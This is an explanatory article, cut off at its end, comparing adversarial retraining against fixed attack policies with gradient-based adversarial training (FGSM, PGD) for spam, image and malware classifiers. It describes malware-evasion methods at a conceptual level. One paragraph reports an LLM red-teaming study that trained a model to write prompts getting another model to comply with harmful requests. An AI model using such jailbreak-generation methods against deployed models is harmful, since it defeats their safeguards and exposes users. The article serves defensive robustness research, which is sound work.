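# Adversarial training against a fixed attacker and gradient-based adversarial training: which defences hold against new attack policies

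## What are the two defences, and what counts as a new attacker?

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with emails and a malware detector does with files. Developers attack their own classifier, then train it on the altered inputs it got wrong, with the correct labels attached.

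The methods differ in where the altered inputs come from. In policy-based retraining, they come from an attack policy, a separate trained model that alters inputs, including ones it has never seen. The developer adds the policy's output to the training data and trains the classifier again. Gradient-based adversarial training needs no separate attack model. The training program computes damaging changes from the classifier's own parameters and recomputes them at every step, because training keeps updating those parameters.

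Developers want either defence to stop attackers other than the one it was trained against. These other attackers cover four quite different cases, and whether the defence works depends heavily on the case.

### A spam filter and its attackers

Early spam filters weighed the words in a message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers beat them by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and how spammers found new tricks after each repair to the filters. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers moved their text into attached images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat the software.

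Most data drift over time, and developers can retrain to keep up. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spam also changes in response to the filter itself. Spam collected before a developer improves the filter is therefore a poor test of the new version.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it while its true label stays the same. Without the condition on the true label, a spammer could trivially succeed by deleting the sales pitch, though the message would no longer be spam. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks as evasion, in which attackers alter the inputs to a trained classifier. Poisoning, in which they tamper with the training data, is a separate subject.

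The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attacker fools the classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier still labels correctly, counting every input the attacker altered, including failed attempts. Suppose a filter blocks 180 of 200 spam emails. An attacker rewrites those 180, and 45 get through. The attack success rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%, and robust accuracy on the rewritten emails is 75%. An evaluator who counts all 200 emails, including the 20 that needed no rewriting, gets a robust accuracy of 67.5%. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used the narrower count and skipped any file that the detector already missed before any changes.

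Neither figure is a property of the classifier alone. Each describes a classifier paired with one particular attacker.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

Biggio, Corona and colleagues described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper they reposted in 2017. The goal in evasion is always a wrong label, but knowledge and capability vary independently of each other.

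A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its design, parameters and training data. Real attackers seldom know that much, but NIST explains that evaluators study such attackers to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the classifier and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for example, know the design but not the parameters.

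In a black-box attack, some classifiers return a score, such as 0.93 for spam, and the attacker can see whether each change lowers it. Others return only the label, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until an attempt succeeds. Anderson and colleagues used "black-box" only for label-only access and called score access "white-box", while NIST counts both as query access, the kind that black-box attackers have.

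An attacker who cannot see the parameters can also train a surrogate classifier on similar data, attack that, and try the results on the real target. This is called a transfer attack. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker has to know roughly which features the classifier uses. For example, inserting code that never runs into a malicious program will not fool a detector that analyses only how programs behave when run.

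The capability set is the list of changes an attacker can make. Dalvi and colleagues simulated one spammer who could add up to 20 words to a message and another who could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. Both spammers had complete knowledge of the filter but different capability sets. For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the capability set as a set *S* of permitted changes. It mainly uses the set in which no pixel value changes by more than a small fixed limit.

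Any change of that sort to an image yields another image, but a similar change to a program or to network traffic can break it. A feasible change is one that someone can make to the real object without breaking what it does. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard gradient attacks ignore this requirement. These attacks adjust the list of numbers that a classifier uses to represent a file, and there may be no working file that matches the adjusted list.

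### Three training schemes

The simplest defence is to retrain the detector once against a fixed attacker, meaning one that is not updated afterwards. Anderson and colleagues trained an attack policy by reinforcement learning. The policy learned by trial and error which changes to make to Windows malware files, choosing from a short list, and was rewarded whenever the detector called a changed file harmless. The researchers added the successful files to the detector's training data and retrained the detector once. They then ran the same policy, with no further training, on files that neither the policy nor the detector had seen.

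Retraining in rounds uses a fresh attacker each time, meaning one of the same kind that the developer has trained or recomputed against the hardened classifier. A round is one cycle of training the attacker and then retraining the classifier. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a general version that attacks each malicious example in the training data, adds the altered versions that evade the classifier, retrains, and attacks the new classifier. It keeps all the earlier examples and stops when the attack finds no new examples that evade the classifier. The attack can be any procedure, but if it is a learned policy, the developer has to train it again in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

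Gradient-based adversarial training shortens the cycle to a single training step. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. Before each adjustment, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how fast the network's error would rise as each part of the input changes, and shifts the inputs in the direction that increases the error fastest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described this as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples to match the current version of the model. Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. PGD takes several gradient steps and keeps the total change within a set limit.

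This last scheme needs a classifier with usable gradients. Anderson and colleagues could not have applied it directly because the detector they retrained was made of decision trees, which have no usable gradients.

Many researchers use "adversarial training" for all three schemes, so a paper's title is a poor guide to which one was tested. But Dyrmishi and colleagues reserve the term for the continuous kind and call the one-off kind "adversarial retraining".

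### Two differences that travel together

Policy-based retraining changes the attacker once or once a round, while gradient-based adversarial training changes it at every training step. The attacker's capability set usually differs too. A malware policy chooses from a list of feasible edits, while PGD can slightly change every number in the input at once.

The two differences tend to occur together for a practical reason. Attacks that produce only feasible examples are slow to run and take specialist work to build, as Dyrmishi and colleagues explain, so developers seldom run them. PGD is fast enough to run constantly, partly because it does not check whether its output is a working object.

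If a gradient-trained detector holds up better than a policy-retrained one, the reason may be the constant updating or the wider search. If it holds up worse, perhaps the training covered changes that no real attacker can make, even though the updating helped. Separating these explanations requires varying one factor at a time. For instance, an experimenter can compute PGD examples once against the original classifier and retrain on those. The attacker is then fixed but has PGD's capability set, so any gap between this defence and full gradient-based training comes from the updating. The number of training examples can also affect the comparison, which is why Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each attack in their main comparisons the same number.

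### Four meanings of "new attacker"

| New attacker | What has changed since training | With a spam filter | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacker of the same kind | The classifier it targets | The same word-adding program, trained again on the repaired filter | Retrain the policy, or rerun PGD, against the hardened classifier |
| Unseen method, same capability set | The way it searches | A different program that also only adds words | Run another attack under the same list of changes or the same limit |
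| Attacker with added capabilities | The changes it can make | A spammer who can now use synonyms as well | Lengthen the list or raise the limit |
| Attacker with different access | What it can learn about the classifier | A spammer who sees only whether a message arrived, and no longer the score | Switch between white-box, score and label-only access, or use a transfer attack |

One common test runs the old policy, unchanged, on files that researchers had set aside. It measures none of the four, because only the files are new. Anderson and colleagues used this kind of test. It is useful for checking whether the retrained detector recognises the policy's usual modifications on unfamiliar malware, but it doesn't show what the policy would do after further training against the new detector.

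Unlike a fixed attack policy, PGD computes its changes from the classifier it is attacking, so running white-box PGD against a PGD-trained network automatically produces a new attacker. Saying that a classifier was tested against the attack used in training is therefore a weak claim for a policy-retrained classifier and a noticeably stronger one for a gradient-trained classifier.

To test a defence against attackers with added capabilities, Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's performance as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. A single point on the curve can make a defence look strong even if it fails just beyond the limit it was trained on.

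Different access is the hardest of the four to interpret. An attacker who knows less usually does less damage, and Mądry and colleagues treat transfer attacks as weaker than white-box ones, so surviving them shows only modest robustness. The exceptions include some defences that hide the gradient without removing the underlying weakness. Biggio and Roli cite one such defence, distillation, which attackers broke by using a surrogate model.

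Tests often change several of these things at once. If a team hardens a detector with its own policy and then tests it against another group's tool, the search method, the list of changes and the access may all differ, so a poor result does not show which of them was responsible.

### From spam filters to gradients, 2004 to 2018

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer makes the lowest-cost changes that get a message through, and the filter adjusts to that spammer. They focused on one move by each side and assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it, an early step towards the black-box attacker.

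These first attacks worked on linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, and for a while the idea spread that more complicated classifiers would resist better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, found it surprisingly robust and credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli explain that this was a mistake, because the attack suited linear classifiers and wasn't designed for the detector under test. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients directly. A classifier's resistance to an attack designed for other classifiers is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attack designed for it.

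Deep-learning researchers came to the subject by another route. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted, by Biggio and Roli's account, to understand what image networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change that would flip a label. They expected visible alterations to the objects or the background but found changes that people could barely see. They named the results adversarial examples and trained networks on them, but each one was slow to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues supplied a one-step gradient method fast enough to use throughout training. Mądry and colleagues then trained against PGD and redefined the aim as resisting every change in a stated set instead of one known attack. Biggio and Roli point out that security researchers had already used projected gradients against other classifiers.

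Learned attack policies for malware appeared at almost the same time. Anderson and colleagues published theirs in January 2018, partly because gradient methods could not in general produce working Windows programs and needed more from the detector than its label. *REPLICANT* (2026), a recent successor, is a reusable policy for Android malware. It also needs only labels, and it can be used both to attack detectors and to harden them.

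## How does each kind of training work, step by step?

Both defences are approximate ways of solving one optimisation problem, which Mądry and colleagues formulated essentially as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, the input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and *y* is its correct label. The classifier's adjustable parameters are θ. The loss *L* measures how badly the classifier does on one input, and is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The attacker chooses a change δ from the set *S* of permitted changes and adds it to *x* to make the loss as large as possible. E is the average over labelled examples from the population of inputs the classifier will receive. The developer looks for the θ that makes this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

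The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. The order matters because the attacker moves second and can tailor δ to θ. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) describes this as a leader-follower game, with the classifier as the leader. Retraining once against a fixed attacker is an easier problem, because the attacker chose its changes for the old θ and does not respond to the new one.

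A classifier with a very small loss for every δ in *S* is safe from every attack that stays inside *S*. This guarantee depends on finding the true inner maximum, which the available methods only approximate for a neural network. It does not cover changes outside *S*.

### One gradient step, then many

The quickest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

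$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* contains one number per input feature, and the sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1. Every feature then moves by the full limit ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the numbers because the limit applies to each feature separately, so moving one pixel does not reduce how far the next can move.

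In a linear classifier with *n* features and weights of average magnitude *m*, FGSM shifts the score by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set to 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

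For a two-class linear model like this one, FGSM finds the exact worst case, because the harmful direction is the same everywhere. The loss of a neural network curves, so a direction that is best at *x* may be wrong a short distance away. PGD deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

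1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any feature that has gone past the limit back to the edge.
4. Repeat from the new point for a set number of steps.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so a search that starts at the original image can reach the limit and still have steps left to change direction.

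To test how close PGD gets to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. This suggests that further restarts would gain the attacker little, though it can't rule out a rare change to the image that raises the loss much more and that gradient steps never reach. Only tests with other attacks can settle whether PGD can stand in for all attacks that rely on gradients.

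### A PGD step by hand

A toy spam filter uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, *x*₁, measures suspicious words and the second, *x*₂, innocent ones. The filter's score is 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.3, and a positive score means spam. A spam email with features (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the filter catches it. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.15, in steps of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the search starts from the email instead of a random point.

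The usual loss for a spam email is log(1 + e^(−score)), which here is 0.40. Its gradient with respect to the two features is about (−1.00, +0.66), so the signs are −1 and +1. The first step moves the email to (0.5, 0.5). Each feature has moved by 0.1, which is within the limit, so the projection changes nothing. The score has dropped to 0.2 and the loss has risen to 0.60, but the filter still catches the email.

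A second step leads to (0.4, 0.6), which is too far because each feature is now 0.2 away from the original. The projection pulls the email back to (0.45, 0.55). The score is now 1.35 − 1.10 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the email gets through. FGSM would have reached the same point in one step of 0.15, since this filter is linear.

Training now uses the altered email with its correct label, spam. One ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights from 3 and −2 to about 3.02 and −1.97, and the constant from −0.30 to −0.25. The altered email then scores about +0.03, so the filter catches it again. No other change within the limit lowers the email's score further, so the new filter catches this email whichever of those changes this attacker makes. In a real training run, thousands of other emails also affect the same weights, including harmless ones that the attack has altered to score closer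 to spam.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues repeated that pair of moves over the whole training set:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current parameters, from a new random starting point.
3. Replace the images with the altered versions and keep the original labels.
4. Update the parameters once, exactly as in ordinary training, to reduce the loss on the altered images.
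5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The program passes over the training set many times, so each image gets a new random start on each pass. For this reason Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within one batch. They trained only on altered images, while Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and altered images equal weight.

The update in step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst-case change depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If δ maximises the loss, then following the parameter gradient at that δ reduces the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient is not zero. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during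 training.

PGD adds a lot of computation to the training loop. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the parameter update. With 7 steps, every batch takes about 8 of these pairs of passes, and with 40 steps it takes 41, where ordinary training takes one. FGSM needs only two, but it produces a narrow range of changes, and at larger limits a network can learn to resist only those. On CIFAR10, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of new FGSM examples correctly and 0.0% of PGD examples with the same limit. Training against PGD can also fail when the network is small, and some of the small networks they trained this way ended up giving every image the same label.

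### Why a gradient step may not lead to a working program

A malware detector usually works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from the file. PGD can alter the vector, but an attacker has to deliver a file.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write feature extraction as a function φ that maps an object to its features. For software, φ is usually not differentiable, so the attacker cannot propagate the gradient back from the features to the code. It is also usually not invertible, because several programs may share one feature vector and some vectors correspond to no program.

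Drebin, an Android malware detector, for example, uses a vector of 1s and 0s to record whether an app contains each of a long list of items, such as permissions and web addresses. A PGD step of 0.1 would change a permission's entry from 0 to 0.1, but an app either has a permission or doesn't. Rounding to 0 or 1 solves that problem but leaves two others. First, changing a 1 to a 0 may mean deleting code that the malware needs, which is why many attacks only add features. Second, features come in groups. A new call to a system function needs valid arguments and perhaps some imported code, which bring features of their own.

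Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features and write them as η. An attacker who aims for *x* + δ ends up at *x* + δ + η. They compare this with the projection step in PGD. Projection is trivial when each pixel has a limit, because the program clips any value beyond it. No similar formula exists for the region of feature vectors that belong to working malware, so the attacker has to build the program and extract its features again to find the resulting vector. The side effects may help or hinder the attack, and in general nobody can calculate which beforehand.

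A working program is also not quite enough. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically.
- The edits must preserve the behaviour that matters.
- The result must look plausible to a human analyst.
- The changes must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The size of the gap varies. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, reports that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on a refined version of the Drebin features. It also describes attacks by Šrndić and Laskov that mapped the altered vector back to a file only approximately and still evaded scanners.

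In principle, a defender can ignore the gap if the classifier withstands every change to the feature vector in a set that covers all the feasible ones. This follows from a proof by Pierazzi and colleagues that a real attack can exist only if there is also a successful attack on the feature vector, under constraints no stricter than the real ones. In practice, it is hard to set a limit on the changes that produces a suitable set. Small limits make sense for images, where the altered picture should look like the original. But Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train your Antivirus* that altered malware has no strict need to resemble the original, so an attacker can keep adding material. A small limit therefore leaves out many real edits. A limit wide enough to include them would also let in a great many vectors that match no program, and the classifier would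 have to resist those as well.

### Training an attack policy

Policy-based retraining avoids the problem because the policy chooses from a list of feasible edits. Each edit should turn one working program into another, so no projection is needed. The inner maximization then becomes a sequential decision problem with four parts.

The **state** describes the file after the edits so far. Anderson and colleagues used 2,350 numbers that summarise features such as the file's header and the frequency of each byte value. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used 32 numbers from the detector's last internal layer, which requires access to the detector's internals.

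**Action.** At each turn, the policy chooses one edit from the capability set. The program can block edits that would add nothing or conflict with an earlier edit, so the policy does not waste attempts on them.

**Reward.** Anderson and colleagues gave the policy 10 points when the detector classified the file as harmless and 0 otherwise. If the detector returns a score, the developer can reward each edit by how much it lowers that score, so the policy gets feedback on every edit and not only on the rare successes. The developer can also favour short attacks by subtracting points for each edit, as *REPLICANT* does in its label-only version.

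An episode covers the attempts on one file and ends when the file evades the detector or the policy reaches its edit limit. Anderson and colleagues allowed ten edits, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues allowed 1,000 or 2,000.

The policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible edit. At first these probabilities are close to arbitrary. The program runs many episodes and records the edits and rewards. It then calculates a return for each edit, which is the sum of the rewards that followed it, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per turn and a file evades the detector on the third edit, for a reward of 10. The third edit then has a return of 10, the second 9 and the first 8.1, so the earlier edits get credit for the later success.

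In the common actor-critic design, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the expected return from each state. Training makes edits that did better than the estimate more likely and those that did worse less likely. This process uses gradients with respect to the policy's own parameters, so the detector does not need to be differentiable.

Long episodes make learning harder because it is difficult to tell which of many edits led to the reward. This is partly why Anderson and colleagues limited episodes to ten edits. In preliminary tests, they also found that longer episodes could lead the policy to repeat one edit over and over, which might fool the detector but would leave an obvious new signature.

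### From a trained policy to a retrained classifier

The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. Train the policy against the current classifier for a set number of edits.
2. Collect altered files, remove duplicates and label them as malware.
3. Mix them with the clean training data and retrain the classifier.
4. Stop, or begin the next round by training a new policy against the retrained classifier.

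Published versions differ in which files they keep. Anderson and colleagues kept only files that evaded detection, and a budget of 50,000 edits yielded 1,543 such files for ransomware. AutoRobust, a system by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, also keeps files that reached the edit limit without evading detection. *REPLICANT* collects examples throughout the policy's training, on the reasoning that a half-trained policy tries a wider variety of edits than a finished one.

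The proportion of altered examples varies widely. Anderson and colleagues added their 1,543 altered files to a training set of 100,000, about 1.5% of the total. Hamm and Mehra, working with images, mixed clean and altered examples one to one. Too many altered examples can make a classifier lose accuracy on clean data. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues partly blamed the mix for some drops in clean accuracy, which became much smaller after they adjusted the mix.

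The label "malware" is correct only if the edits preserved the malware's behaviour. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of their altered files in a virtual machine and found that two did not run properly, even though the edits were supposed to be safe. They also found, perhaps more worryingly, that their editing software left recognisable traces, such as unusual section names, in the files it modified. A classifier trained on those files may learn only to spot the editing software. It would then look robust against this policy but be no more robust against an attacker with other tools. To check, one could run harmless programs through the same software and see whether the retrained classifier starts to flag them.

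AutoRobust runs 15 rounds, each starting with an untrained policy and ending after a fixed number of edits and a single pass of retraining over the mixed data. Li and colleagues instead stop when the attack finds nothing new. This rule is only as reliable as the attack, because a policy that has trained too briefly also finds nothing.

### An attack network that needs only one pass

A learned attacker can alter an image in one step instead of through a sequence of edits. Hamm and Mehra trained a small network that takes an image and its true label and outputs the altered image. They used gradient ascent, adjusting the network's parameters to raise the classifier's loss, and limited how much any pixel could change. Once trained, the network needs one forward pass to alter a new image, whereas PGD would need dozens.

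This network is an attack policy, because it works on images it has never seen. Yet it searches within the same pixel limit as PGD, and Hamm and Mehra's main method updates the attack network and the classifier in turn throughout training. So learned attackers can be updated often, and they do not have to choose from a short list of edits. However, such a network can only produce changes that its structure can express, and Hamm and Mehra's had just three layers of 300 units. It also needs gradients from the classifier, so it has the same gap as PGD on programs.

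### What each method needs

| | Gradient-based training with PGD | Attack policy trained by reinforcement learning | One-pass attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the classifier | Yes, at every step | No | Yes, while the attack network trains |
| Capability set | A set with an easy projection, such as a limit on each feature | A list of edits that keep the object working | Usually a limit on each feature |
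| Access to the classifier | Full | Labels are enough, and scores speed up learning | Full, or a surrogate |
| Main computing cost | One extra forward and backward pass per PGD step | Tens of thousands of trial edits or more per policy | Training a second network |
| Are the examples real objects? | Yes for images, often not for programs | Yes, if the edits are sound | Yes for images, often not for programs |

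Access matters less for defence than it may appear from the table, because developers who are hardening their own classifier can see everything inside it. *REPLICANT* uses the detector's scores when it generates training examples. The choice between methods depends more on whether the classifier has usable gradients, whether somebody can write a sound list of edits, and how long each trial takes.

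The last of these can rule a method out. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a detector that reads reports of what a program does in an isolated test environment. Each report takes 150 seconds to produce, and a round involves 50,000 to 200,000 edits, so they estimated that 15 rounds with real programs would take about seven years on their equipment. They instead edited the reports directly, following rules about which entries a real program could change and which other entries would have to change with them. This took 45 hours on average.

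Defenders can use this shortcut but attackers cannot, because an attacker needs a program that runs, while a defender needs only the features such a program would have. The shortcut works only if the rules are right. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked theirs by hand on a small number of altered runs, so the rest are valid only if the rules also hold for programs that nobody tested.

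## What happens to the attacker once the classifier has been retrained?

When an attack policy runs on a collection of malware files, it produces some kinds of adversarial example often and others rarely or never, so the policy defines a probability distribution over adversarial examples.

Retraining fits the classifier to the distribution of examples that the attacker's current policy produces. Classifiers work best on inputs that resemble their training examples, and the attacker's inputs will do so as long as the policy stays the same. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, pointed out that an attacker can change the distribution at any time by changing the policy's parameters. The attacker also has good reason to do so, since the old policy was trained against a classifier that is no longer in use.

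### Two routes past a detector

Suppose a policy disguises 90% of malicious files by route A and the other 10% by route B. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.7, so the policy's overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88.

The developer collects the successful files, 92% of which come from route A, and retrains the detector on them. Route A's success rate drops to 5%. The few route B files have no effect, so route B still succeeds 70% of the time. The attacker's old policy still uses route A on 90% of files, so its overall success rate falls to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5%.

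A fresh policy gets almost no reward from route A and plenty from route B, so training shifts its probability towards B until it succeeds about 70% of the time. A developer who tests only the old policy sees its success rate fall from 88% to 11.5%. But the highest success rate this attacker could achieve has fallen only from 90% (using route A every time) to 70%.

More generally, suppose a policy uses route *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that route succeeds against the retrained detector with probability *sᵢ*. The old policy's success rate is the weighted average Σ *pᵢsᵢ*, while a fresh policy can approach the largest *sᵢ*. The average is never larger than the maximum, and here it is likely to be much smaller, because retraining on a policy's own output most reduces the success of the routes that policy uses most. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use the maximum to define robustness. They call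 a detector robust with probability *p* against a capability set if the best possible policy using that set succeeds at a rate of 1 − *p*. The retrained detector in the example has a *p* of 0.3.

Both tests also depend on how the policy chooses its edits. If the old policy had dropped route B, further training might never bring it back, because a policy gets no reward for a route it never tries. This is one reason to train a new attacker from scratch. *REPLICANT* adds a bonus during training that keeps the probabilities spread out, but at test time its policy always takes the most probable edit. An old policy that did this in the example would use route A every time and succeed on only 5% of files, so the retrained detector would look even better.

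In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to write prompts that get a second model to comply with harmful requests, and measured how much the prompts for the same request differed from each other. After 12 rounds of attacker training against an unchanged target, the prompts kept 49.6% of their original spread. When Tava also retrained the target after every second attacker update, they kept 89.1%. Retraining the target apparently makes the attacker keep searching for new prompts instead of settling on ones that already work.

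The evidence is thin because there was only one run per condition. Retraining the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Prompts that resembled earlier successes kept an advantage right after the target's updates, so these fairly small updates blocked old routes less thoroughly than in the two-route example.

### Malware detectors that catch everything, then nothing

Hu and Tan's attack, MalGAN, is a neural network that alters a list of 160 entries, each recording whether a program calls a particular system function. It can change any number of entries from "not called" to "called", but not the reverse. Hu and Tan retrained a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, on MalGAN's output. The retrained detector caught 100% of the old examples, including those made from programs set aside for testing. They then retrained MalGAN, and after one pass through its training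 data, the same detector caught 0% of its new examples. Hu and Tan alternated the two kinds of retraining ten times and got the same results each time.

These conditions favour the attacker, because MalGAN has no limit on how much it adds and does not have to produce a working program. Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, ran a similar test on three attack networks and five types of detector. After retraining, the detectors caught 100% of the old examples in all 15 pairings. Once the attack networks had retrained too, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector's score on old examples therefore did not predict how well it would detect new ones.

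A perfect score against a retrained attacker doesn't prove that a detector is robust either. Mal-LSGAN, one of the three networks, never evaded the retrained random forest or a second tree-based detector, but Mal-D2GAN evaded the same two types of detector almost every time. The comparison isn't exact, because each detector was retrained on examples from the network it was tested against. Still, Mal-LSGAN may have failed more because it is a weak attacker than because the detectors are robust.

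### Eighty rounds of FGSM

Hamm and Mehra ran many more rounds with a simpler attacker, the one-step gradient attack FGSM. FGSM has no parameters to train, but an evaluator can still simulate an old attacker by computing altered images on one classifier and reusing them on another.

The experiment started with an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits. Each round computed FGSM examples on the current classifier, then retrained it on a mix of clean images and these new examples. The table gives the error rates when each pixel can change by at most 0.2, which is a tenth of the full range from −1 to 1.

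| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | Attack recomputed on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.933 | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.933 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.011 | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.816 |
| After 2 retrainings | 0.904 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.840 |
| After 80 retrainings | 0.087 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.131 |
| Attack updated at every step | 0.157 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
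| Attack updated at every step, with sensitivity penalty | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.027 |

The first retraining cuts error on the first attack from 93.3% to 1.1%, but recomputing the attack against the retrained classifier brings error back up to 81.6%. The second retraining deals with the second attack but undoes the defence against the first, which now causes 90.4% error. Each retraining used only the latest adversarial examples, so nothing in the training preserved the defence against earlier ones. Keeping all the old examples, as Li and colleagues do in their framework, is meant to prevent this.

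The attacks also became specialised. The second FGSM attack produced changes that worked on the retrained classifier but often failed on the original, undefended one. They caused only 21.5% error there, although that classifier is otherwise very easy to fool.

After 80 rounds, the recomputed attack caused 13.1% error, down from 81.6% after one round. This was still ten times the error on the 80th attack, which the classifier had just trained on. The improvement was less consistent on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs. At the smallest of four limits, the error caused by the recomputed attack rose from 53.3% after one retraining to 58.8% after 40. At the largest limit, it fell from 53.3% to 33.8%.

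### The sensitivity penalty

Ordinary gradient-based training ignores how the attack will respond to each update of the classifier. Hamm and Mehra wanted each update to take this response into account. For an attacker that takes one step of size ε along the gradient, they used the chain rule to show that the classifier should minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,L(\theta, z_i, y_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_{z} L(\theta, z_i, y_i)\big\|^2\right]$$

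where *zᵢ* is the altered version of image *i* and *N* is the number of images. The first term is the usual loss. The second is the sensitivity penalty, which is large wherever a small change to the image would change the loss a lot. Those are the places where one more gradient step gains the attacker most, so the penalty reduces what the next attack can achieve. The derivation assumes that the attacker follows the raw gradient. The experiments used FGSM, which keeps only the signs, so the formula is approximate for the attack that Hamm and Mehra actually ran.

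Training with the penalty while updating the attack at every step reduced error on the recomputed attack to 2.7%, compared with 13.1% after 80 separate rounds. The improvement probably comes from the constant updating, because the same training without the penalty reached 2.6%.

The penalty made more difference on stored attacks. The worst error from any attack in the table was 8.5% with the penalty and 15.7% without. But at a limit of 0.3 the penalised classifier did slightly worse (14.4% error against 13.0%), and on CIFAR10 each version resisted the recomputed attack better at two of the four limits. The penalty did not protect against every attacker within the limit, since Hamm and Mehra's learned attack network still fooled the penalised classifier.

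### Freezing PGD's examples

Against a linear classifier, PGD shifts every input from one class in one direction and every input from the other class in the opposite direction. If a developer computes these examples once and trains the classifier on that fixed set, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the shifts, and a new attacker only has to reverse them. Recomputing the examples during training prevents this, because the shifts change as soon as the classifier starts to rely on them.

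In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a linear classifier on recomputed PGD examples. The classifier uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker may alter six numeric fields, such as age and weekly hours.

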